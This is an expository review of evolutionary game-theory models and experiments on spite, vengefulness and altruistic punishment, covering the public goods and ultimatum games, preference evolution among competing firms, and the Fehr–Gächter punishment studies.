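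Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker had already applied similar reasoning in 1979 to the oversized territories that Patel and colleagues re-analysed, and called the behaviour indiscriminate spite. If each unit of space reduces the owner's fecundity by a fraction *a*, the stable territory size is 1/(*aN*).

If claiming each unit reduces fecundity by 5%, animals in a population of ten should each claim two units and give up 10% of their fecundity. In a population of a thousand, they should each claim 0.02 units and give up 0.1%. Indiscriminate harm can therefore be stable in any finite population, but it becomes negligible in a large one.

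Patel and colleagues found that the stable size does not depend on how many of the young move to other groups. If few move, an owner's neighbours are closer relatives, which favours sparing them, but the owner's young also compete mainly with the neighbours' young, which favours harming them. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so only the size of the whole population matters.

Patel and colleagues also list a model by the philosophers Rory Smead and Patrick Forber among those that predict harm in small populations. When population size can change, harm may help to sustain itself, because attacks that reduce the number of survivors leave each remaining animal with fewer rivals, so the next attack benefits the attacker more. This can't go on indefinitely, because very small populations tend to die out.

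### Relative payoff in the public goods game

In the standard public goods game, punishment narrows the gap with the target but leaves the punisher's relative payoff unchanged. Spending one token removes three from the target, which lowers the average payoff of the other three players by *d*/(*N* − 1) = 1, the same amount the punisher loses. This result depends on the group size and punishment ratio. With the same ratio, spending a token would raise the punisher's relative payoff by half a token in a group of three and lower it by a quarter of a token in a group of five.

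When several players punish, each one's relative payoff improves, but only because of what the others spend. If three contributors each spend two tokens punishing one free rider, each contributor moves from 6.7 tokens below the average of the others to 1.3 below. A contributor who spends nothing while the other two punish also ends up 1.3 below.

Selection on relative payoff also works against contributing. A token in the project costs the contributor 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4, so it lowers the contributor's payoff relative to each of them by a full token. This would be true even if contributing were profitable. If each token returned 1.2 to every member instead of 0.4, four full contributors would earn 96 each. If one of them withheld everything, that player would earn 92 and the others 72, so the free rider would have given up 4 tokens to make each of three rivals lose 24.

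Here the harm reaches every rival, so it is not diluted across the group. If an act takes *d* from each of *k* rivals, the condition becomes *c* < *kd*/(*N* − 1), so population size matters less when the act affects a larger share of the population. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, discusses a related problem that Forber and Smead identified, in which increasing the benefits of prosocial behaviour can raise the fitness of spiteful individuals relative to prosocial ones enough for selection to favour spite.

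### Large populations that compete in small groups

Small numbers of competitors do not require a small population. The standard model of selection among strategies is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows if it earns more than the population average. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the population using strategy *i*, and *g*<sub>ij</sub> is the payoff of *i* against *j*, then

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> × (Σ<sub>j</sub> *g*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> − average payoff in the population)

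The population in this model is infinite. A harmful strategy always earns *c* less than a peaceful one, because both are equally likely to meet attackers, and it dies out. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, kept the infinite population but made selection depend on local outcomes. In their version each individual's success depends on the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's:

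d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> (*g*<sub>ij</sub> − *g*<sub>ji</sub>) *x*<sub>j</sub>

An attacker now finishes *d* − *c* ahead of a peaceful opponent, so attacking spreads whenever it harms the victim more than the attacker. This is the earlier condition with *N* = 2. Morgan and Steiglitz also allow intermediate cases in which selection subtracts only a fraction β of the opponent's payoff. They call β the degree of spite, and attacking then spreads if *c* < β*d*.

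Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, discusses this model alongside one by Christian Hilbe, in which an infinite population divides at random into groups of *N* that interact and reproduce locally. Hilbe's equation corrects each payoff by an amount proportional to 1/*N*. For an attack, it gives the condition *c* < *d*/(*N* − 1), the same as in a single population of *N*. Local reproduction makes the attack advantageous, as it does in the bacteria and wasps, but these groups form at random and so need not contain relatives.

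When everyone in a large population competes with everyone else, harming a rival brings almost no advantage. The victim's loss creates opportunities for all its competitors, and the attacker gets only a tiny share of them. In a population of a thousand, an attack that lowers the attacker's fitness by 1 unit would have to lower the victim's by more than 999 units for the attacker to come out ahead.

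Karev also let populations with different degrees of spite (β) compete, and found that the winner depends on the game. The population without spite won in one prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the population with full spite won in another. This difference is weak evidence about the advantages of harming others, because it comes from the sign of the payoff for mutual defection. Once defection is common, defectors in Karev's model grow at 1 − β times that payoff. The payoff was 1 in the game that the population without spite won, so a lower β meant faster growth. It was −2 in the game that the fully spiteful population won, so a higher β meant a smaller loss.

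### Fair offers through spite

Researchers can use the ultimatum game to study how spite affects the behaviour of its targets. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, simplified the game to two possible offers. A proposer either splits the sum equally or keeps a larger share (0.9 in their simulations). A responder either accepts every offer or refuses unequal ones. This gives four strategies. Selfish players make unfair offers and accept anything, and spiteful players make unfair offers but refuse them from others. Lenient players make fair offers and accept anything, and strict players make fair offers and refuse unfair ones. Each player in a pair takes each role once.

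| Payoff to the player in this row | against selfish | against spiteful | against lenient | against strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Lenient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If players meet at random, the spiteful strategy dies out because it never earns more than the selfish one. Forber and Smead therefore added *negative assortment*, a tendency for players to meet others with a different strategy more often than by chance. When a responder refuses an unfair offer, the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, so spiteful players can invade a selfish population if negative assortment exceeds 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Fair proposers are protected because both players would lose 0.5 if a fair offer were refused, which gives the responder no advantage over the proposer.

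Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting mixtures. With random meetings, 71% of populations became entirely selfish, and the rest became mixtures of lenient and strict players. With a negative assortment of 0.15, none became entirely selfish. About 73% settled on a mixture of spiteful and lenient players, and 27% on lenient and strict ones. The average share of fair offers rose from 29% to 61%. It fell to 44% at a negative assortment of 0.30, because stronger assortment increased the proportion of spiteful players in the mixture.

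Spite mattered even more when a few offspring received a random strategy. When players met at random, every population then ended up almost entirely selfish. At an assortment of 0.15, every population contained both spiteful and lenient players, and 47% of offers were fair. Forber and Smead distinguish the refusal of unfair offers here from punishment. Unfair offers are common in such a population, so making one violates no expectation, and the refusals persist only because they harm other strategies more than the refuser's own.

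Forber and Smead point out that small populations generate negative assortment of 1/(*N* − 1), since individuals don't meet themselves. Combined with their condition, this means that refusing an offer is advantageous if the offer is smaller than 1/*N* of the sum. In a group of thirty, that would favour refusing offers below about 3%. In experiments people often refuse offers of less than 30%, which small population size alone could explain only if no more than three people were competing. Forber and Smead also suggest that encounters between groups produced negative assortment in human evolution, in which case the explanation depends on how people treated outsiders as well as on the size of their groups.

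*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) compared people's refusals with their choices in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In two large experiments, some of those who refused unfair offers divided the money fairly themselves, while others were spiteful. These two groups resemble a population with both strict and spiteful players. The mixture that spite produces in Forber and Smead's model contains no strict players, so that mixture accounts for only some of the people who refuse.

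Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, added strategies one at a time to finite populations in which payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. When only selfish and strict players were present, they did equally well. Adding lenient players helped the selfish, who exploit them, and adding spiteful players cancelled that advantage. This is because selfish players earn 0.4 more than strict ones against the lenient and 0.4 less against the spiteful, as the table shows.

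Fair strategies overtook selfishness only when Zhang and Fu added players who refuse offers that are too generous as well as offers that are too low. In these populations, fair strategies were the most common at every population size, while spite and selfishness became rarer as populations grew.

### When large populations do not remove spite

In other models, spite does not depend on having few rivals. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) adds a second trait to the ultimatum game, making each player either prejudiced or unprejudiced. Prejudiced players favor one another, raising low offers and lowering high demands by an amount *e*. With unprejudiced players they do the reverse, reducing high offers and raising low demands.

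Low offers and demands were 0.1 and high ones 0.5. When two prejudiced players both use the spiteful strategy, each adds *e* to the low offer and subtracts *e* from the high demand. If *e* is 0.15, they offer 0.25 and demand 0.35, so both deals fail. If *e* is 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so both deals succeed. The threshold is *e* = 0.2, half the difference between the high and low amounts. Above it, the frequency of spiteful strategies jumped, and the jump became sharper as the population grew from 10 to 100. In the largest population, with strong selection, almost everyone became prejudiced and about half used a spiteful strategy.

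Prejudice works like a greenbeard in this model, because the same trait both identifies a player and determines how that player treats others. Spiteful players avoid most of the cost of spite by making deals with their own kind, so it does not matter that they have many rivals. Patra and colleagues report no sharp rise when players were hostile to outsiders without also favouring insiders. It is less clear how much harm the spiteful players do. Above the threshold, all offers between prejudiced players succeed, so there would be few refusals in a population made up almost entirely of them, and many members with spiteful strategies would seldom meet anyone to harm.

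Spite might also evolve through reputation. Forber and Smead, and Patra and colleagues, cite a 2004 model of this by Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary, based on *indirect reciprocity*, in which individuals respond to how they have seen someone treat others. If onlookers leave a known attacker alone, the attacker may make up for its losses from the attack by being attacked less later. This benefit depends on whether others see and remember the attack, so it need not disappear in a large population. If the attacker eventually gained more than it lost, the attack would be selfish rather than spiteful in Hamilton's sense.

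In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty consider harm that benefits the actor through a shared resource. The owner of a resource that renews itself, such as a stock of food, repeatedly offers a share to someone who can harvest it. Harvesting depletes the resource, which has time to recover if they fail to agree. When the resource grew quickly enough to recover despite continued harvesting, fair deals were common in the simulations and refusals were fairly rare. When it grew slowly and recovered only if a deal failed, players often refused each other while it was depleted and divided it fairly once it had recovered.

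Refusing can raise a player's payoff here. Suppose a full resource yields 1, a depleted one yields less, and the two players split every harvest equally. If they refuse whenever the resource is depleted, each gets 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25. If they always agree, the resource stays depleted and each gets half the smaller yield every round. For players who expect to meet many times, refusing is better if the depleted yield is less than half the full one. The refusal is spite only if one looks at a single round. Population size also had the opposite effect to the one it has on spite among few rivals. In larger populations, refusals became more common, up to a point, as players expected more rounds together, while in small ones chance largely hid the effects of payoffs.

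## Spiteful preferences as credible threats

When a few rivals compete, an attacker can come out ahead because its victim loses. A willingness to harm others can also benefit someone by changing how others behave. If people know that someone would rather lose money than accept an unfair offer, they may make that person better offers, which the person will seldom have to refuse. Players who refused unfair offers in Forber and Smead's model lacked this advantage because proposers treated every responder alike.

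A threat to retaliate deters only if it is believed. Suppose a thief can take goods worth 10 from an owner, who can then retaliate, losing 4 himself and making the thief lose 15. Once the goods are gone, a self-interested owner has no reason to lose another 4, and a thief who knows this will steal. An owner who enjoys revenge will retaliate. If the thief knows this, he expects to lose 5 overall and leaves the goods alone, so the vengeful owner keeps them without having to retaliate.

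Economists call a disposition like this a *commitment device*, because it commits its holder to an act that would be against their self-interest when the time came. Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960, and Robert Frank later argued that emotions provide them.

### Selection on preferences

Most evolutionary models of games let selection act directly on behaviour, such as attacking or refusing an offer. In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, individuals pursue their own preferences, and selection acts on those preferences through the payoffs they produce. Someone may want to see a rival fail, but that wish spreads only if people who have it get higher payoffs than people who don't. It can spread because successful people have more children, who inherit or learn their preferences, or because others imitate them.

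In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) separate two effects of caring about something other than one's own payoff. The direct effect lowers a player's payoff, because the player no longer chooses the action that maximizes it given what the opponent does. The indirect effect comes from the opponent's reaction and may raise the player's payoff.

If the preference departs only slightly from self-interest, the direct loss is tiny, because small changes around the best choice barely affect the payoff. The opponent's reaction can have a much larger effect. In a companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues argue that in almost every game some small departure from self-interest therefore benefits its holder. Whether the departure is towards spite or kindness depends on the game.

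### Two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns

*x*(1 − *x* − *y*)

Each firm tries to maximise its own profit minus a share *s* of its rival's profit. A self-interested firm has *s* = 0, and a firm with a spiteful preference has a positive *s*. Given the rival's output *y*, the firm's preferred output is

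*x* = [1 − (1 − *s*)*y*] / 2

Two self-interested firms each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. If one firm is instead spiteful, with *s* = 1/3, it produces more because extra output lowers the price its rival receives. The rival knows this and produces less, since additional units earn it less when the price is low. In equilibrium, the spiteful firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.12, while its rival produces 0.3 and earns 0.09.

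If both firms have *s* = 1/3, each produces 0.375 and earns 0.094. The table gives a firm's earnings for three values of its own *s* and its rival's.

| | Rival has *s* = 0 | Rival has *s* = 1/3 | Rival has *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has *s* = 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| Firm has *s* = 1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| Firm has *s* = 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

Against a rival with *s* = 1/3, a firm earns more with *s* = 1/3 than with any other value, so that level of spite is evolutionarily stable. If all firms share some other value of *s*, a firm whose value is slightly closer to 1/3 earns more than the rest.

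A firm with *s* = 1 cares only about the difference between its profit and its rival's. It always produces 1/2, which is also the output that selection on relative payoff would favour if these two firms were the whole population. Here the firms belong to a large population and selection depends on each firm's own profit, so extreme spite does badly once it is common, because two firms with *s* = 1 drive the price to zero.

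The firm with *s* = 1/3 is selfish in Hamilton's sense, because it earns more than it would with *s* = 0, whether its rival has *s* = 0 or *s* = 1/3. The population as a whole loses, however, since two spiteful firms earn 0.094 each and two self-interested firms would have earned 0.111 each. Their customers gain, because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.25. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), which studies groups whose members all care about each other to the same degree, more altruism or less spite never lowers the group's total payoff at a stable equilibrium, though greater altruism can lower it at an unstable one.

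### When opponents give way

The spiteful firm benefits because its rival responds to higher output by producing less. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when one player doing more of the action reduces the other's benefit from doing more of it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, driving straight becomes less attractive as the other driver becomes more likely to do so. Actions are *strategic complements* when one player doing more increases the other's benefit from doing more.

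Complementary efforts favour altruism. Suppose two partners work on a joint project, and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. A partner who contributes *x* while the other contributes *y* earns *x*(1 + *y*/2 − *x*). Two self-interested partners contribute 0.67 each and earn 0.444. If one partner values the other's earnings a third as much as their own, that partner contributes 0.73, and the self-interested partner responds by raising their contribution to 0.68.

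The altruist now earns 0.446, a little more than before. Its self-interested partner earns 0.465, so the altruist earns less than its partner but more than either member of a self-interested pair. Two altruists paired together earn 0.469 each, which is more than the 0.465 a self-interested newcomer earns when paired with one of them.

Both examples belong to one family of games, in which a player earns *x*(1 + κ*y* − *x*). The number κ is −1 for the firms and 1/2 for the partners. The evolutionarily stable weight on the other player's payoff is

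κ / (2 − κ)

This gives −1/3 for the firms and +1/3 for the partners. Economists developed the formula in stages. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Helmut Bester and Werner Güth considered only weights between 0 and 1, which allowed altruism and self-interest but not spite. They found altruism stable when κ was positive and self-interest stable when it was negative. Friedel Bolle allowed negative weights in 2000 and found that spiteful preferences replaced self-interest. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, extended the result to a wider range of games.

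An evolutionarily stable preference resists newcomers, but a population that starts elsewhere might never reach it. Heifetz and colleagues proved that if κ is nonzero and between −2/5 and 1/2, populations converge on κ/(2 − κ) from any starting mixture that includes every weight from −1 to 1. The two firms have a κ of −1, which is outside that range. Their preference is still stable, but this proof does not show that every starting mixture leads to it.

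Heifetz and colleagues' general formula shows that selection for spite depends on how the opponent reacts, not on whether the actions harm or help. The two are easy to confuse in this family of games because actions that are substitutes also harm the other player, and actions that are complements help. Someone with a spiteful preference does more of an action that harms others and less of one that helps them. If the actions are substitutes, the opponent responds by doing less harm or giving more help, which benefits the spiteful person.

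A housemate who doesn't mind others' discomfort and leaves the kitchen dirty may find that the others clean it. Cleaning is helpful, but the housemates' efforts are substitutes, because one person's cleaning reduces the need for anyone else's. If actions are complements, an opponent responds to more harm with more harm and to less help with less help, so altruism is advantageous instead.

### When opponents cannot tell

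The spiteful firm earned 0.12 because its rival knew about its preference and cut output to 0.3. A rival that does not know keeps producing 1/3, so the spiteful firm produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 that a self-interested firm would earn. Spite also fails when it is already common, if a firm's preference does not influence its rival's output. A self-interested firm facing a spiteful rival that produces 0.375 then produces 0.313 and earns 0.098, more than the 0.094 that spiteful firms earn against each other.

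Selection therefore disfavors spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them. Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that only self-interest was stable under incomplete information. Heifetz and colleagues cite four other papers that reached a similar conclusion in different settings, including work by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya.

Spite can be profitable even if rivals only sometimes recognise it. If almost all firms are self-interested, a firm with *s* = 1/3 gains 0.0089 when its rival recognises it as spiteful and loses 0.0031 when its rival does not, so it gains on average if recognition occurs in more than about 26% of encounters. With *s* = 0.1, the gain is 0.0034 and the loss is 0.0003, so the required share is about 8%. This share approaches zero as *s* does.

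Heifetz and colleagues prove a similar result for a different bias, overconfidence about the returns to one's own actions. The bias that evolves is smaller when opponents observe it less often, but it disappears only if they never observe it. It is also smaller, but still present, if individuals spend part of their time on tasks without an opponent, where a bias can only do harm.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even rare signals, if they fully reveal an opponent's preferences, can upset an equilibrium in which each player's action is the only best reply to the other's. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that almost uninformative signals cannot, however often players receive them. A vague reputation known to everyone may therefore do less to sustain a spiteful preference than a clear one known to only a few people.

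Opponents may also learn from behaviour, without knowing each other's motives. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players who repeatedly choose the best reply to the other's last action reach the same equilibrium as players who know each other's preferences. In the two-firm game, the spiteful firm begins by producing 0.389 while its rival produces 0.333. The rival then cuts back to 0.306, the spiteful firm raises its output to 0.398, and within a few more rounds they are very close to 0.4 and 0.3. The argument requires people to interact long enough to adjust, and preferences to change more slowly than behaviour.

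### Faking it

A player who profits from a reputation for spite would profit more by having the reputation without the preference. When its rival produces 0.3, the spiteful firm earns 0.12 by producing 0.4, but it would earn 0.1225 by producing 0.35 if the rival didn't notice. Heifetz and colleagues cite an argument by Daron Acemoglu and Muhamet Yildiz that if anyone can claim a disposition at no cost, opponents will ignore such claims and behaviour will return to that of self-interested players.

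Frank answered that faking emotion is costly. People who blush when they lie cannot easily stop blushing, and a mutant with conscious control over such reactions might also react more slowly to predators and enemies. Heifetz and colleagues modelled this, again using overconfidence. Individuals in their model could display a stronger or weaker bias than they had, at a cost that grew with the square of the difference.

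Populations ended up with some genuine bias and a display that exaggerated it. If *c* is the cost of a one-unit difference between the two, the genuine bias is 4*c*/(1 + 4*c*) of the displayed one, which is four fifths when *c* is 1 and half when *c* is 1/4. If the model also applies to spite, people would look more vindictive than they are, and a smaller share of the vindictiveness they display would be genuine when deception is easier.

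### Cheaper ways to be tough

A firm could be tough without a spiteful preference by always producing 0.375, whatever its rival was like. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object that most earlier models left out such players because they assumed that everyone chooses the best reply according to their own preferences. Once fixed actions are possible, the preferences that Possajennikov identified are no longer the only stable strategy.

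In the two-firm example, a firm that always produces 0.375 earns 0.094 against a firm with *s* = 1/3, the same as another firm with *s* = 1/3 would earn. Firms with fixed output can therefore become more common by chance. But they never reduce their output, so threatening them is pointless, and a self-interested firm can earn 0.098 against them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also take up an objection from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, known as the *secret handshake*. Two spiteful firms earn 0.094 each, but they could earn 0.125 each if both cut output to 1/4. Newcomers that recognise each other could produce 1/4 when they meet, while treating established firms as everyone else does and earning the same against them. They would spread, so if any preference is possible and opponents can observe it, no wasteful preference should last.

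DiGiovanni and colleagues respond to both problems by penalising complexity, since working out a best reply to an opponent's preferences takes more effort than always taking the same action. In a single game, even a small penalty removes the spiteful preference, and the only evolutionarily stable strategy is the fixed action that self-interested players would choose, an output of 1/3 in the example. The penalty also blocks the handshake, because newcomers would incur it in every encounter for being able to recognise each other, but would almost never use that ability while they were rare.

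The result changes when individuals play many different games. A player who relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while a player with a preference can use the same weight on others' payoffs in all of them. In numerical experiments, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that if each game-specific rule carried a large enough penalty, populations again converged on altruistic or spiteful preferences. The strength of the preference depended on the mixture of games.

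This makes spiteful preferences more plausible in animals or people that face varied conflicts than in those that face the same one repeatedly. The argument still requires players to observe each other's preferences, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call a substantive assumption. They justify it with results showing that, under certain conditions, players who interact repeatedly can learn each other's preferences, but they acknowledge that players often have reasons to mislead.

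### Revenge that outlives its use

Vengefulness is a spiteful preference aimed only at those who have done wrong. Whether it benefits the person who has it depends on how many potential wrongdoers know about it. In the earlier example, a self-interested owner loses 10 when a thief takes his goods, and a vengeful owner loses 14 because he loses another 4 by retaliating. If the vengeful owner deters every thief who knows he is vengeful, he does better than a self-interested owner as long as more than two sevenths of thieves know.

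When the threat of revenge deters every thief, selection does not favour mild revenge over severe revenge. Suppose another owner would spend 50 to ruin a thief. While every thief knows this and stays away, he does exactly as well as the owner who would spend 4. But he loses 60 each time a thief arrives who doesn't know about him, so he does better than a self-interested owner only if more than five sixths of thieves know. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) makes this point about selection in the training of machine-learning systems, but it applies to any process that selects on results.

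Macé and colleagues also suggest that a simple wish to punish may be easier to acquire than the ability to judge when punishment will be useful. Someone who acquired the wish because it was simpler would still want to punish where punishment no longer deters anyone.

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand (2019), whom Macé and colleagues quote, reviewed research on revenge and found little sign that people have deterrence in mind when they take it. People mention deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, and they feel better about revenge that changed the offender's behaviour. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they give more weight to matching the offence than to preventing another. In economic games, they also take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again.

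These findings concern what people want, not why vengefulness evolved. The commitment explanation requires people to take revenge even when it does not benefit them, because someone who took revenge only when they expected to gain from it would be no more frightening than the self-interested owner, whose threats the thief ignored. But people would behave the same way if vengefulness had evolved for some other reason, which Macé and colleagues do not rule out.

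Jackson and colleagues also report that vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do. Any protection they gain from vengefulness does not seem to make them feel safer, though people who already feel threatened may also be more likely to become vengeful.

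## Punishment as a way to sustain cooperation

A vengeful owner who frightens off thieves keeps his own goods safe. Someone who punishes a free rider protects a shared fund, so most of the benefit goes to other people, including contributors who never punish. A self-interested person has little reason to do this among strangers. Yet some economists and anthropologists, including Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Robert Boyd, think that people readily punish free riders anyway and that large-scale human cooperation depends on it.

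Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, describe strong reciprocity as a tendency to cooperate voluntarily if treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate. Strong reciprocators do both even when neither benefits them, unlike people who return favours in the hope of receiving more or who help in order to be seen helping.

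Defenders of strong reciprocity accept that people favour relatives, trade favours and protect their reputations. They argue that these motives don't explain why people also cooperate in large groups with strangers they will never meet again. In their view, strong reciprocators make this possible by punishing people who hold back, because even selfish people will contribute if they expect to be punished otherwise.

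### Contributions with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested this on 112 students at the University of Zurich. The students played the public goods game with the group size, endowment and returns described earlier. Each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied among students.

Forty students stayed in the same group throughout, while the other 72 moved to a new random group every round. The computer listed the other members' contributions in random order and without names, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a grudge across rounds.

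A punisher paid 1 token to assign the first point, and each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Further points cost more, and all ten cost 30 tokens in total. If a lone free rider had earned 44 tokens, one point from each of the three contributors would remove 13.2, slightly more than the 12 tokens the free rider gained by not contributing.

The students behaved very differently from how selfish players would if they all knew the others were selfish too. Such players would not pay to punish in the tenth and last round, since no later round could repay the cost, so none of them would contribute in that round either. They would then have no reason to punish in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so punishment would make no difference.

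| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | All ten rounds, without punishment | All ten rounds, with punishment | Last round, without punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In stable groups, 53% of players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5% of the same players contributed everything in the last round with it. Players whose contributions had drifted towards zero over ten rounds gave much more in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had punished them. Stable groups mostly settled on full contribution, but players who changed groups never settled on a common level.

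Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others in their group. In stable groups, those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 points and so lost about two thirds of their earnings. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and how much more they gave had no clear effect on the number. In stable groups, 89% of those punished for contributing less than their whole endowment raised their contributions in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, 78% did so, by an average of 3.8 tokens.

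A punisher in a changing group could expect to gain almost nothing from this improvement. A target who gives 3.8 tokens more adds 1.5 tokens to the earnings of each member of their next group, but the punisher has only a 3 in 23 chance of being in that group. The punisher's expected return in the next round is therefore about 0.2 tokens, and punishing cost at least 1 token. In a longer working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) described another version in which no two players ever met twice, and found that punishment and contributions did not differ significantly from those in the randomly changing groups.

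Punishment costs both sides money, and players used it most in the early rounds, so groups took time to benefit from it. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, while groups with changing members did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, the gain was about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing ones. In encounters too brief for people to learn from being punished, the same willingness to punish would leave everyone poorer.

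In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment, in which no two players met more than once. They introduced the term altruistic punishment for the punishment they observed. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. In most cases, players who had contributed more than average punished players who had contributed less than average.

### Anger

The working paper opens with the oil crisis of 1979, when American motorists queuing for petrol got into fistfights with drivers who pushed in, and one driver was shot dead for it. The people who defended the queue were unlikely to see the offender again, so they could expect no future reward. Fehr and Gächter thought anger motivated these people. In their experiments, free riding also provoked strong negative emotions, including anger, in players who contributed. These emotions were stronger the further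 a free rider's contribution fell below those of the rest of the group.

If free riders expect this anger, it works as a commitment device, like the vengeful owner's taste for revenge. *On hotheads and dirty harries* argues that people punish more because they feel angry than because they judge that someone has behaved unfairly.

In the 2002 experiment, players rated how angry they would be in imagined situations, such as meeting a group member who had contributed almost nothing while the others gave a lot. Anger ratings tend to rise and fall with ratings of similar emotions, including envy, so someone asked only about anger may report it when they mainly resent the other person's larger earnings. This matters for strong reciprocity because an envious player may punish to close the gap in earnings, regardless of the effect on cooperation.

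In a 2004 experiment, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues used brain scans to study the motive for punishment. Participants entrusted money to a partner, who could return a fair share or keep it all. The researchers scanned participants as they decided whether to punish partners who had kept it all. Reward-related activity in the dorsal striatum was stronger when punishment took money from the partner than when it was only symbolic. Participants who showed more of this activity when punishment was free also spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it.

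People seem to expect satisfaction from punishing, and to pay more to punish when they expect more satisfaction. But the punishers in de Quervain's study were punishing partners who had cheated them, so the brain scans are as consistent with a taste for revenge as with a wish to uphold a norm of cooperation.

### Punishment by bystanders

Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people punish when they have no personal wrong to avenge. They let uninvolved people, or *third parties*, watch others play and then pay to reduce the players' earnings. In 2004 they reported that most third parties punished a person who had shared a sum unequally, and that they spent more on punishment the less the person had shared. Many also punished players who had exploited a cooperative partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Victims punished more heavily than third parties.

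Defenders of strong reciprocity see punishment by witnesses as the clearest sign that people enforce norms and do not merely take revenge. This result is contested, however. In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, victims of unfair treatment punished the offender but witnesses did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the money the offender had gained than moral anger at how the offender had gained it.

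Part of the disagreement comes from how the experiments were run. In earlier experiments, third parties often decided in advance how much they would spend on punishing each possible action by the other person. They had to predict how they would feel, and people may predict more indignation than they later experience. Participants whose only possible action is to punish may also feel expected to do so. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* reports an experiment designed to remove such influences. If its result holds generally, victims do most of the punishing in everyday life, and bystanders punish much less than earlier experiments suggested.

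The evidence that punishment by group members sustains cooperation is much stronger. Herrmann and colleagues ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Punishment kept contributions from collapsing in every city, but contribution levels varied widely, partly because players in some cities also punished those who contributed. People punish even when the target will not find out until the session is over, and they contribute as much as when punishment is visible immediately.

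### Fifteen societies

University students are too unusual a group to support claims about humans in general, so Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied fifteen populations around the world, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small-scale farmers. Their study, published in 2006, used three games, which participants played for real money (Jarrett, 2006, *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?*).

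The first game was the ultimatum game. The second was a third-party game, in which an observer could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had divided a sum unequally. The third was a dictator game, which measured generosity without any threat of punishment.

In every society studied, people were more likely to punish the less equally someone shared. In some societies, few people would pay to punish even a very unequal division, while in others most would. Societies that punished more were also more generous in the dictator game.

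Henrich and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with genes and culture evolving together, with punishment making generosity advantageous and so encouraging it. But a correlation across fifteen societies cannot show which way the influence runs. Generous people may be more offended by meanness and so more willing to punish it, and strong markets or religious institutions might encourage both traits. Observers in the third-party game also had to state in advance what they would do, so the criticism of that method applies here too, although it is hard to see why the method would produce differences between societies.

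### Why punishers should disappear

If the experiments are right that many people will pay to punish free riders with no prospect of gain, their ancestors must have passed on a disposition that left them worse off and benefited everyone around them. This is the same difficulty that punishment solves for cooperation, so punishment itself also needs an explanation.

The standard public goods game shows how punishment can sustain cooperation. A large population contains free riders, contributors who never punish, and punishers, who contribute and also spend 2 tokens to take 6 tokens from each free rider in their group. People meet in random groups of four, and strategies that earn more become more common. The share of free riders is *d*, and the share of punishers is *p*.

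A punisher expects to meet 3*d* free riders among the other three members and so spends 6*d* tokens, which a second-order free rider saves:

punisher's earnings = non-punishing contributor's earnings − 6*d*

A free rider saves 12 tokens by not contributing but expects to lose 6 tokens to each of 3*p* punishers. Free riding therefore pays better than contributing whenever

12 > 18*p*

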